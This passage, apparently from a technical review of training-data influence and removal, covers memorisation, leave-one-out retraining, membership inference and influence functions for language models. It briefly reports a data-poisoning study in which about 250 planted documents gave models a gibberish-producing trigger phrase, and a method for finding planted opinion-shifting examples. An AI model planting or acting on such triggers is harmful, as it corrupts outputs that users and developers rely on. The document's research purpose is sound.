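In both problems, about 37% of the training examples are singletons when there are as many subpopulations as examples and all subpopulations are equally common. To reach nearly the best possible accuracy, any learner must then retain a fixed fraction of all the information in its training data, regardless of the size of the dataset or the length of the examples. Brown and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial data from the cluster problem and recovered over 97% of the bits of singletons by querying them.

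These theorems assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, but in real text and images they are not. The theorems also depend on singletons, which disappear with enough data. Feldman and colleagues calculate that, for bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, a learner with k examples of a cluster must retain roughly d/k bits about them in total. Simple learners need little more than that as long as k is at most √d. With ten examples instead of one, the total falls to about a tenth and the amount per example to about a hundredth. In the cluster problem of Brown and colleagues, the total falls much faster, roughly as d/4ᵏ.

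In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues study learning with convex losses. In their set-up, examples come in pairs, and a coin flip decides which of each pair goes into the training data. They measure how many bits the model reveals about the coin flips, at most one per pair. For some problems, any learner that comes within ε of the lowest possible expected loss must reveal on the order of 1/ε² bits on at least one data distribution. If the loss also curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate, it must reveal on the order of 1/ε bits.

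These are also the numbers of examples needed to reach that accuracy, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A learner that uses no more data than it needs must therefore reveal a fixed fraction of its training examples, and Attias and colleagues construct an attacker that can identify them. Their proof requires the number of weights to exceed the square of the number of examples. A learner with more data than it needs can use a random subset of sufficient size and ignore the rest, so the fraction can shrink.

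The sample mean from the previous section shows that a model can reveal examples that barely affect its loss. Suppose each example is a list of a million numbers, each +0.001 or −0.001 at random, and the model is the average of 100 such lists. An attacker multiplies the model by a list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The sum is typically within about 0.0001 of zero for a new list, but about 0.01, a hundred times larger, for a training list. Yet the squared loss is about 0.99 on a training list and 1.01 on a new one. Every example has the same small effect on the loss, but anyone who has a training list can tell from the weights that it was used. This contradicts the second step of the argument if weak dependence refers to the loss.

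### How sensitivity is spread across examples

Between the typical cat and the mislabelled dog, most examples in practice resemble the cat. Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, derive an estimate of how much a model's output on a training example would change if the developer removed that example:

change in output ≈ prediction variance × prediction error

The prediction variance measures how uncertain the model is about its output for a given input. The change from removing an example is the prediction error multiplied by this variance, so it is large only if both are large. A model usually predicts a typical example confidently and correctly, so removing it should have little effect. For instance, an error of 0.5 and a variance of 0.4 give a change of 0.2, while an error of 0.01 and a variance of 0.05 give 0.0005.

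Nickl and colleagues compared these estimates with the true changes on three image datasets and found that the estimates roughly preserved the ranking of the examples. The true changes were extremely small for most examples, and a small fraction of the data accounted for most of the large ones. Many of the sensitive images were ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. As Nickl and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of clothing, the estimated sensitivity became concentrated in fewer and fewer images. These models were much smaller than current language models, and the result about training is based only on the estimates.

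There is evidence that small groups of examples can have a large effect on larger models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The planted documents all taught the same behaviour, so the result does not establish that any one of them mattered much.

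The first step of the argument therefore holds for typical examples, which resemble many others in the training data, but not for all. Erasure requests may often concern the exceptions, such as the only web page about a private person.

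## What training with and without one example shows

A developer can measure one example's effect directly by training one model with the example and another without it, then comparing the two. This method is called leave-one-out retraining, and its result depends on which properties of the models the developer compares.

### Weights, predictions and distributions

A single number, the seed, usually fixes all the random choices in training. We write A(D, s) for the model trained on dataset D with seed s, and z for the example.

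To compare weights, the developer trains A(D, s) and A(D∖z, s) and measures the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. To compare predictions, they give both models the same text and take the difference in loss. To compare distributions, they repeat both kinds of run with many seeds and check whether the two collections of models differ. The definition of exact removal refers only to the distributions.

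Leaving out a page can greatly change the weights from a single training run without changing the distribution of models that training produces. Suppose training ends in one of a thousand possible models, all equally likely, and leaving out the page only changes which seed leads to which model. Two runs with the same seed, one with the page and one without, then end with different weights, perhaps very different, but the distribution is exactly the same. Nobody could therefore tell from the finished model whether the page was in the training data.

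### One passage in a pre-training run

Speck and Shepard trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with four runs for each of eight seeds. The four runs were identical to the last bit until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of them each received a different 194-token passage, in a row that replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch. One passage described Jimmie Nicol, who briefly drummed for the Beatles and whose full name appears four times in the training data. Another described an invented session pianist, Gizmo Harrington, and the third consisted of random characters. The fourth run, called the twin, kept the original row. After that step, all four runs trained on the same text in the same order.

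Fifty steps later, the models that had trained on one of the prose passages predicted it better than the models that had trained on the other. The difference was 0.039 nats per token for the pianist passage and 0.044 for the drummer passage, or about 4% more probability per token. It had the same sign for all eight seeds. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard no longer detected a difference for either passage.

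The evidence that the effect faded is much stronger for the pianist than for the drummer. With eight seeds, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025 nats on the pianist passage, so it would probably have detected an effect of 0.039 if it had lasted. For the drummer, the difference had to be 0.079 nats to have the same chance of being detected, so an effect of 0.044 could have lasted to the end of training undetected.

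The new row also contained 830 tokens of surrounding text that the twin was not trained on, so Speck and Shepard compared the two prose conditions with each other. By the end, one group of models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had not trained on. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to drift common to all the altered runs. If they had compared the models only with their twins, they could have mistaken it for an effect of the passage.

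The weights behaved quite differently from the predictions. At the end of training, the altered models were on average 235 units away from their twins, while twins with different seeds were 533 units apart. Changing one row out of about 2.4 million therefore moved the weights 44.1% as far as changing the seed. At every checkpoint, the distance between altered models and their twins was the same for all three passages to within 2%, so it can't be used to tell what the passage contained.

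To find out whether this movement mattered for prediction, Speck and Shepard measured the loss barrier between models. They mixed the weights of two models in different proportions and tested each mixture on text that neither model had trained on. If w₀ and w₁ are the two sets of weights, and a is the share of the second model in the mixture, then

barrier = the maximum, for a from 0 to 1, of loss( (1 − a)w₀ + a·w₁ ) − [ (1 − a)·loss(w₀) + a·loss(w₁) ]

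The barrier is close to zero if every mixture predicts about as well as the original models, and high if the mixtures are much worse, as when the two models lie in separate valleys of the loss. The average barrier between twins with different seeds was 4.93 nats, with losses of about 3.2 for the models and about 8.1 for the worst mixtures. The average barrier between an altered model and its twin was only 0.148 nats, or 3.0% of that.

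The two percentages are not on the same scale. Models with different seeds can compute nearly the same function with their hidden units arranged differently. This inflates the distance between them, so 44.1% is a lower bound. The barrier between seeds is already high in the range the loss can reach, while distance has no upper limit. The barrier also depends on average loss, so it could miss large changes in a few predictions.

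The experiment covered one small model, one pair of prose passages and one point in training with 98% of the steps still to come. The effect of a passage seen near the end of training would have had much less time to fade.

### How a small change grows

The weights moved so far because each step of training acts on the result of the step before. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write this as a recursion for plain stochastic gradient descent. If two runs use the same batches except for one example, and the gap between their weights is still small, then

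gapₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − αₜHₜ) · gapₜ + (a push from the example, if it is in the batch at step t)

Here αₜ is the step size, I is the identity matrix, and Hₜ is the curvature matrix, which describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Each step shrinks the gap in directions where the loss curves gently upwards, and enlarges it where the loss curves downwards or curves upwards so sharply that the step overshoots. A gap that grows by 4% per step becomes about seven times as large in 50 steps, even if neither run ever uses the example again.

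The GPT-2 runs used a more elaborate optimiser, but their early growth followed the same pattern. For the pianist passage, the average distance from the twin was 1.4 units after about 50 steps and 8.7 after about 100, an increase of nearly 4% per step. Growth then slowed, and the distance reached 220 units about halfway through training and 237 at the end.

The loss on each training batch followed a different pattern. At step 200, the altered runs differed from the matching unaltered runs by about 0.001 nats, only because their batches contained different text. The difference fell below 0.0001 within ten steps, so a measurement at step 210 would have missed almost all of the disturbance. The difference then rose to about 0.01 around step 300 and declined to about 0.0015 by the end.

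The losses probably stayed so close because both runs kept training on the same text. That training corrects differences between the models that make predictions worse, but it does little about differences that hardly affect the loss, which can persist or grow.

The first step of the argument is therefore wrong about the weights of a single run, which can depend on one example almost as much as on the seed. This does not make removal hard, because a removal method does not need to reproduce the exact weights of the model trained without the example. Speck and Shepard warn against using distance between weights to verify removal, because arbitrary changes to the weights can increase that distance as easily as changes that affect the model's behaviour.

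### Comparing distributions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose measuring an example's effect on the distribution. They choose a measurement m, such as a model's loss on a particular page, and define

distributional influence of z = Δ( distribution of m over runs on D, distribution of m over runs on D∖z )

where Δ is any measure of how much two distributions differ. It could be the difference between their means, which gives the usual notion of influence, or between their variances. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

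Removing an example can change how much outcomes vary between training runs without much changing their average. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. They also removed random tenths of the data from two small datasets and ranked these subsets by how much their removal changed the mean and, separately, the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only about 10%, as expected by chance.

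In *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) had earlier defined a similar quantity, the statistical distance between the distributions of a model's predictions when it is trained with and without an example. If the distance is the difference in mean accuracy on the example itself, it equals Feldman's memorisation score. Ye and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, because it limits how well anyone can infer from the predictions whether the example was in the training set. Differential privacy limits the same kind of difference, but for every possible dataset and for an observer who has the weights. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, for instance, a test that wrongly flags 1% of absent examples can correctly flag at most about 1.1% of those present.

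Ye and colleagues avoided retraining by calculating leave-one-out distinguishability from the formula for extremely wide networks. The calculation took 40 minutes of processor time, compared with 100 hours for retraining ordinary networks, and its results correlated well with the actual changes in prediction. In experiments on images, the predictions that revealed most about an example were those on the example itself or on something very close to it, so it makes sense to begin testing for a page's influence with the model's predictions on that page.

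Leaving out one example can have only a weak effect on the distribution, as an experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues illustrates. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients, then retrained it with one example left out at a time. They also predicted each retrained network's output on one fixed query by following the derivative of the weights through training, and compared these predictions with the actual outputs.

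For single runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged the outputs over hundreds of seeds for each omitted example, the correlation approached 90%. Leaving out an example shifted the average output by a tiny amount that differed from one example to the next, and seed noise had hidden this shift in the single runs. The networks were trained with independent seeds, so the result did not depend on pairing runs that shared a seed.

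### How many runs a small effect needs

The number of runs needed to detect an effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer trains n models with an example and n without it, all with different seeds, and measures the loss on some page. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an effect of size e to equal two standard errors,

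n = 8σ²/e²

With an effect of 0.001 and seed noise of 0.05, n is 20,000 runs in each group, or 40,000 in total. The chance of detecting the effect is then about one half, because random error will push the measured difference below the threshold as often as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 39,000 runs in each group. If the effect is half as large, the number of runs needed quadruples.

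Using the same seeds in both groups can reduce the number, because some of the noise cancels in each pair. If the losses of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

n = 8σ²(1 − ρ)/e²

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the 20,000 pairs to 2,000, and a correlation of 0.99 reduces them to 200. The developer still needs several seeds. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that the seed can significantly alter an example's influence, so a single pair gives the effect for that seed only.

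Pairing works well just after the runs separate, when their weights are almost identical, but the correlation can disappear as they diverge. At the end of Speck and Shepard's runs, the barriers of different altered models with the same seed were practically uncorrelated, so pairing hardly helped on that measure. On the pianist passage, their detection threshold implies that the paired difference varied between seeds by about 0.022 nats. Reducing two standard errors to 0.001 nats would take about 1,900 pairs. At almost ten hours per run, those pairs would take more than four years of computing for one passage and a very small model.

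### Membership inference with thousands of models

Researchers can use the same models to study many examples by training each model on a random part of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did with image classifiers. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, each trained on a random half of a larger collection of text. The paper studies membership inference, but its method also compares training with and without each example.

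Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack. About 64 of them were trained on any given example, and the rest were not. The researchers fitted one bell curve to the example's losses in the first group and another to its losses in the second. They then took the example's loss in the model under attack and calculated how much more likely that loss was under the first curve than under the second.

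The test's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained once through an amount of text suited to their size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with about a billion, although it did not fall steadily with size. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of reference models does not explain the modest results.

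Repeated training on the same text made the examples much easier to identify. An attack on a model with 140 million weights and about 524,000 training examples had an AUC of 0.60 after one pass, 0.86 after two and 0.94 after three. After 13 passes, the attack was almost perfect.

The attack's results for single examples were unstable. Hayes and colleagues used each of 128 models as the target, with the others as references. When a target had trained on an example, the estimated probability of membership averaged 0.543 and typically varied by 0.143 between targets. The attack could therefore classify an example as training data for one model but not for another, even though both had trained on it. For many examples, the distributions of loss with and without training on the example overlap so much that the attack's result depends mainly on the seed.

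Longer examples, those with unusual words, and those used late in training were easier to identify as training data. But even easily identified examples were hard to recover from the model. Of the 1,000 examples with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Even for the most exposed example, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of recovering the text.

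### Thousands of documents in one pair of runs

Averaging over documents instead of seeds requires training fewer models, which makes the comparison practical for a larger model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the order in which the model saw it. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training with the original seed, but replaced 0.2% of the text segments with documents of their own. The institute's released model served as the twin trained without those documents, so they needed to train only one new model.

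The documents came in 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data. Training on thousands of new documents also improved predictions on similar documents the model had not seen. Unseen research papers became easier to predict by 0.042 nats per token, while training on a particular paper added only 0.023. Without the matched partners, Banaei and colleagues would have attributed the combined cross-influence of many papers to each paper's self-influence.

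For 4,832 pairs in which neither document had appeared in the earlier training data, training once on a document lowered its loss by 0.022 nats per token on average. Because the coin flip made the two groups comparable, this average also estimates the generalisation gap on these documents. It is slightly below the 0.025 nats that Speck and Shepard could reliably detect, so the pianist passage could still have had an effect of about this size at the end of training, even though they did not find it.

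The average effect was clear, but single documents were hard to identify. Banaei and colleagues compared each document's loss in the new model and the twin, and reached an AUC of 0.767. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents, they caught only 3.8% of the training documents. An improved score and a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31.4%. It was much easier to detect that the model had trained on a whole collection, with 13 matched pairs giving an 80% chance of detection.

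Few outsiders could obtain an exact twin, but they may not need one. A model trained on the same data with a different seed gave 92% of the twin's advantage over guessing, and 14 pairs were enough, compared with 13 for the twin. As in the GPT-2 runs, sharing a seed made little difference by the end of training.

The effects also faded, though not completely. Documents that appeared in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Yet the effect at the end depended only weakly on when a document had appeared. The step size fell steadily to zero, so early documents had larger effects at first, but those effects had more time to fade. After later training to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained.

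When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers up to 32 times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. In this range, removing one of eight copies should therefore undo about an eighth of the effect. Four to eight copies were enough to identify most papers individually.

These figures come from one model, at a stage that followed 4 trillion tokens of earlier training. The effect of a page from the start of that earlier training had far longer to fade. Each inserted document also began at the start of a text segment, which makes it easier to detect than ordinary training text.

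### Larger models and widely copied text

Most of the evidence on larger models comes from tests that don't compare the model with a retrained one. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied 18 such tests to OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, after matching the texts inside and outside the training data for quality, date and vocabulary. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Results improved from 1 billion to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. One of the two best tests scored 0.59 on text from the main stage of training and 0.78 on text from the next stage, largely because the latter included collections of maths problems that were unusually easy to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the texts, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42. A high score can therefore reflect differences between the texts more than the effect of training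 on them.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, on the same 747 sentences from six novels, to avoid comparing different texts. The training data of both families are public, so Nik Khah could count the copies of each sentence in each. If copies matter, a sentence should be relatively easier to predict for the family trained on more copies of it. The results went in that direction, but only slightly. Among sentences from the same novel, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion weights, where −1 would be a perfect relation. For models with about 13 billion it was −0.07, which could be due to chance. The difference in copies explained less than 1% of the variation.

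Nik Khah also changed one word in some of the sentences. The models assigned a higher probability to the original in more than 90% of cases, but the effect was about as strong for sentences that appeared once in the training data as for those that appeared a hundred times. A higher probability for the exact wording of a page is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on that page.

Several factors may explain why hundreds of copies of a sentence left a fainter trace than Banaei and colleagues found with eight copies of a paper. The sentences had only 10 to 16 words, so there were few tokens over which noise could average out. Their copies were also spread over the whole of training, and the two model families differ in much more than how often each sentence appeared in their training data. Nik Khah's result mainly shows the limits of what an outsider can detect by comparing existing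 models. It does not establish how much the loss on a sentence would change if a developer removed its copies and retrained.

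## Influence functions as estimates of one example's effect

Researchers usually estimate the effect of one training example by using a single trained model instead of retraining. The standard tool is the influence function, a formula from statistics for how much one observation affects a fitted model. It contains a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, which seems to support the first step of the argument. Developers can also use the formula to try to remove an example, by applying the estimated change to the weights instead of retraining.

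### Deriving the formula

Let θ be the model's weights and ℓ(θ, z) its loss on an example z. Training minimises the average loss

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

The gradient of a loss, written ∇, has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian of J, written H, is a matrix that describes the curvature of J, or how its gradient changes as the weights change. The curvature is large in directions where the loss rises steeply on both sides of the minimum, and close to zero where the loss is almost flat.

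Suppose training has reached the weights θ* that minimise J. To remove z gradually, add (ε/n) ℓ(θ, z) to J and lower ε from 0, which leaves the data unchanged, to −1, which deletes z. Let θ(ε) be the minimum for each value of ε. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/n) ∇ℓ(θ(ε), z) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H θ′(0) + (1/n) ∇ℓ(θ*, z) = 0

This equation gives the rate θ′(0) at which the minimum starts to move. The influence function assumes that it keeps moving at that rate until ε reaches −1:

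(weights without z) − θ* ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z)

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *Better Hessians Matter*. The effect on the loss for any example q follows by multiplying the change in weights by the gradient for q:

change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(θ*, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z)

If q is the removed example itself, this estimates its self-influence. For any other q, it estimates cross-influence.

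The sample mean is a simple check on the formula. Suppose 100 numbers have a mean of 1, and one of them is 3. With the loss (3 − θ)², the gradient at the mean is −2 × (3 − 1) = −4 and the Hessian is 2, so the estimated shift from removing the 3 is (1/100) × (−4)/2 = −0.02. The other 99 numbers add up to 97, so their mean is about 0.9798 and the true shift is about −0.0202. The estimate is 1% too small because deleting a number also removes its share of the curvature, which the formula leaves out.

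### What the 1/n factor implies

The factor of 1/n appears because training averages the loss over n examples. A model that generalised badly would have the same factor, so it comes from the size of the dataset, not from good generalisation. The factor supports the conclusion of the first step for typical examples in a large dataset, but not the reason given for that conclusion.

The formula multiplies 1/n by the gradient and the inverse Hessian, and either of these can be large. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) explains why for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Examples that the model predicts badly have larger gradients, so outliers can dominate the weights. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss on the other examples rises as the weights change. If that loss barely rises in some direction, the inverse Hessian is large there,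 and removing one example can move the weights far in that direction.

A flat direction can cancel the 1/n completely. Suppose that one weight, w, affects the prediction for only one of n photographs, the only one of its species. The correct prediction is 1, the model predicts w, and a small penalty on large weights pulls w towards zero. The part of J that involves w is

(1/n)(w − 1)² + (0.1/n) w²

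The minimum is at w = 1/1.1, or about 0.909. Without the photograph, only the penalty remains and w falls to zero, so the true shift is −0.909 for any n. The Hessian is 2.2/n, and its inverse cancels the formula's factor of 1/n. The gradient is only −0.18 because the model already fits the photograph well, so the formula gives a shift of −0.083, less than a tenth of the true effect.

The same error occurs in any model with squared loss whose predictions are linear in its weights. The estimated change in the prediction on the removed example equals the true change multiplied by 1 − a, where a is Bachmann and colleagues' measure of how strongly a prediction responds to the example's own label. For the sample mean, a is 0.01, so the estimate is 99% of the true change. For the photograph, a is 0.909, so the estimate is only 9% of the true change. The formula therefore understates self-influence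 most when a model has memorised an example, so a small estimate does not show that the true effect is small.

### From logistic regression to deep networks

Koh and Liang tested the formula on logistic regression with 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss. Regularised logistic regression has a single optimum, which every training run approaches, so seed noise could not hide these small effects.

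Estimating influence in neural networks requires further approximations. The Hessian of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, has about 15 quadrillion entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang compute only the Hessian's products with particular vectors, which avoids computing the whole matrix. A network's Hessian may also have no inverse, because the loss can be flat in some directions. Researchers therefore usually add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

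Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found much poorer agreement in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They also removed one example at a time, but they continued training the finished network without it instead of retraining from scratch. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the examples in the right order and about 0 if the order is random. For a tiny network trained on flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, which lessens the problem of flat directions. When they widened a network from 8 units per layer to 50, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

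In a small image network, the estimates ranked the most influential examples well but were much less accurate for examples with low scores. For a large network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, Basu and colleagues tried two test images, and the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was below 0.15 for both. However, the comparison with retraining was itself unreliable. When they trained the original network for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of a single photograph.

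### The question that the formula answers

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that the formula is often accurate, but as an estimate of something other than the effect of retraining. Retraining starts from the initial weights and may reach a different optimum, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the trained weights, and damping penalises any such move. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so when a network trains further without an example, some of the change comes from the extra training.

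Bae and colleagues define a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. Its weights minimise

(difference from the current predictions on the training data) − (1/n) ℓ(θ, z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²

where θ* now stands for the trained weights, even if they are not at a minimum, and λ is the damping constant. This raises the loss on one example while keeping the model's other predictions and its weights close to their current values.

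They tested this on several networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, deleting 20 random examples one at a time. For a simple network, the formula's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from the original starting weights, 0.35 with further training from the trained weights, and 0.99 with the new target. For a deeper network, ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. The low correlations are imprecise because they come from only 20 deletions, but the formula matched the new target much better than retraining.

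This distinction matters for removal because a model that matches the new target keeps its other predictions nearly the same, while a retrained model may not, particularly if the removed example had high cross-influence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the new target for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that the original form of the influence function performs poorly in practice.

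Some of the disagreement comes from errors in approximating the Hessian. In experiments on small networks, Hong and colleagues found that better approximations consistently produced better influence scores.

### Differentiating through a training run

Unrolled differentiation instead follows the example's effect through training. It multiplies the example's gradient by 1 + ε each time the example appears in a batch, then works backwards through every update to find how the final model responds to a small change in ε. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that this accounts for the optimiser and for when the model saw the example, and does not require training to have reached a minimum. The original formula uses only the final weights, so it ignores the optimiser and when the model saw the example.

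Unrolled differentiation normally needs every intermediate set of weights. Bae, Lin and colleagues approximate it from six saved copies of the model. They tested their method mainly by removing groups of examples and averaging the results over several seeds, and it predicted the effects of removal better than earlier methods.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the seed and compute the derivative exactly. They explain the reason for fixing the seed by splitting the error of a prediction into two parts:

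average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between seeds

Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data removes the second part, which no estimate based on the data alone can reduce.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups of examples and retrained with the same seed. For an image classifier, each group was 1% of the training data, or 500 pictures. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, each group was 1% of the fine-tuning data. The correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more data, because a derivative describes only small changes.

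These tests did not remove single examples. If the effects of different examples simply add up, the ordinary correlation across random groups should be about the same as across single examples, so the results are encouraging. But a few examples with large effects can dominate this correlation, so the estimates for typical examples could still be poor. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard training procedures often need some modification to do so. Computing the influences on a single test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

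### Why long training runs are harder

In *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested how long a stretch of training the method can handle. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million weights on a mix of web text and arithmetic. To check the estimates, they removed random groups of 512-token blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

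For the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation gave no usable score for about 45% of the blocks. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as the calculation worked backwards. Over the whole run, growth at this rate would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰, while the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10³⁸. Lee and colleagues then limited the derivative's size at each step, which gave every block a score, but the scores hardly predicted the results of retraining. The rank correlations for two seeds were 0.22 and 0.17, each based on only 12 groups, and could easily have been due to chance.

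The method worked well over short stretches. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues attributed the effects of 100 steps at a time, starting from four checkpoints. The median correlation was at least 0.99 for three of the stretches and at least 0.86 for the fourth. For the smaller model, the median correlation dropped to −0.08 when they extended a stretch to 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size, so the length may not be the only reason.

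Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 runs suggest why a correct derivative can predict poorly over a long training run. Replacing one row of text made the weights of the two runs move apart quickly at first, but the distance levelled off later in training. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, so it need not level off in the same way, and it can keep growing long after the real difference between the runs has stopped growing.

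The rankings of single blocks also depended on the run. When Lee and colleagues rescored the same blocks with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation with the original scores was at most 0.09. Broader patterns were more stable. For example, worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. In a separate test averaged over three seeds, they removed all the worked examples from a later stage of training, and the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks. A group can therefore be essential even if the ranking of its members changes from run to run.

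### Single examples averaged over seeds

A test by Li, Le and colleagues (2026) in *LoRIF* comes closest to the question of removing one page. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 Wikipedia passages and chose 50 at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out one of these, for a total of 2,550 models. Models with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order. Li and colleagues measured every model's loss on 487 test passages, then averaged the effect of each removal over the seeds.

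LoRIF estimates influence from compressed gradients to save storage. Li and colleagues averaged its scores over the 50 models trained on all the data and compared them with the measured effects. The average rank correlation was 0.397, compared with 0.365 for an earlier method, LoGRA. Li and colleagues chose the passages at random, so this result applies to ordinary passages and not just those with high scores. The estimates are therefore informative about single examples, but they get much of the ranking wrong.

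Part of the shortfall may come from noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds. If the effects measured with two independent sets of 50 seeds had a correlation of only 0.5, even perfect estimates of the true average effects would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measurements. Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF, but it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test passages, not the uncertainty from using 50 removed passages and 50 seeds.

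Compression probably explains some of the shortfall too. In a larger test, Li and colleagues removed random halves of the training data. LoRIF's best correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.39 for EK-FAC, a slower method that uses uncompressed gradients. A method that ignored curvature reached only 0.06.

Each of the 1,024 passages made up about a thousandth of the data. In a training set of a billion pages, a typical page's effect would be far smaller relative to seed noise.

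### Scores that change with the seed

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, examine how consistent influence scores are across training runs. They trained a small network on handwritten digits in two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images. One of these images scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Scores from three widely used methods varied considerably when they shuffled the data.

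This inconsistency may arise because an example can have different effects in different runs. Lee and colleagues' scores predicted one run accurately but did not transfer to others. A developer who wants to match the distribution of retrained models therefore cannot rely on the score from a single run.

Panda and colleagues instead define influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it. For long training runs, they approximate the two sets of outcomes by bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres μ apart. If μ is 3, a test that wrongly flags 5% of the models trained with the example will correctly flag about 91% of those trained without it. If μ is 0.1, it will flag only about 6%, so the two groups are nearly indistinguishable.

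This resembles the distributional influence of Mlodozeniec and colleagues. To avoid retraining, Panda and colleagues estimate μ from gradients collected during a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, their method could identify planted training examples that changed the model's opinions. The experiment tested whether the scores can find harmful data, not whether they match the effect of removing one ordinary example.

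### Finding the examples that taught a property

High influence scores can help find relevant training data even if they do not predict the exact effect of removing it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They removed every training sentence with a particular property, such as a certain grammatical construction or a fact about the world, and trained a second model on the rest. The two models started from the same weights but saw their data in independent orders, so the comparison did not hold all the randomness fixed or average it out over many seeds.

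If the first model had learned the property and the second had not, the removed sentences were probably responsible. Sindlinger and colleagues then checked whether three types of influence function gave those sentences high scores. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property. A developer who searches for influential text to meet an erasure request may therefore find related pages instead of the page that taught the model a fact. Because the test removed whole groups of sentences, it does not show how much any one sentence mattered.

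### What low agreement means

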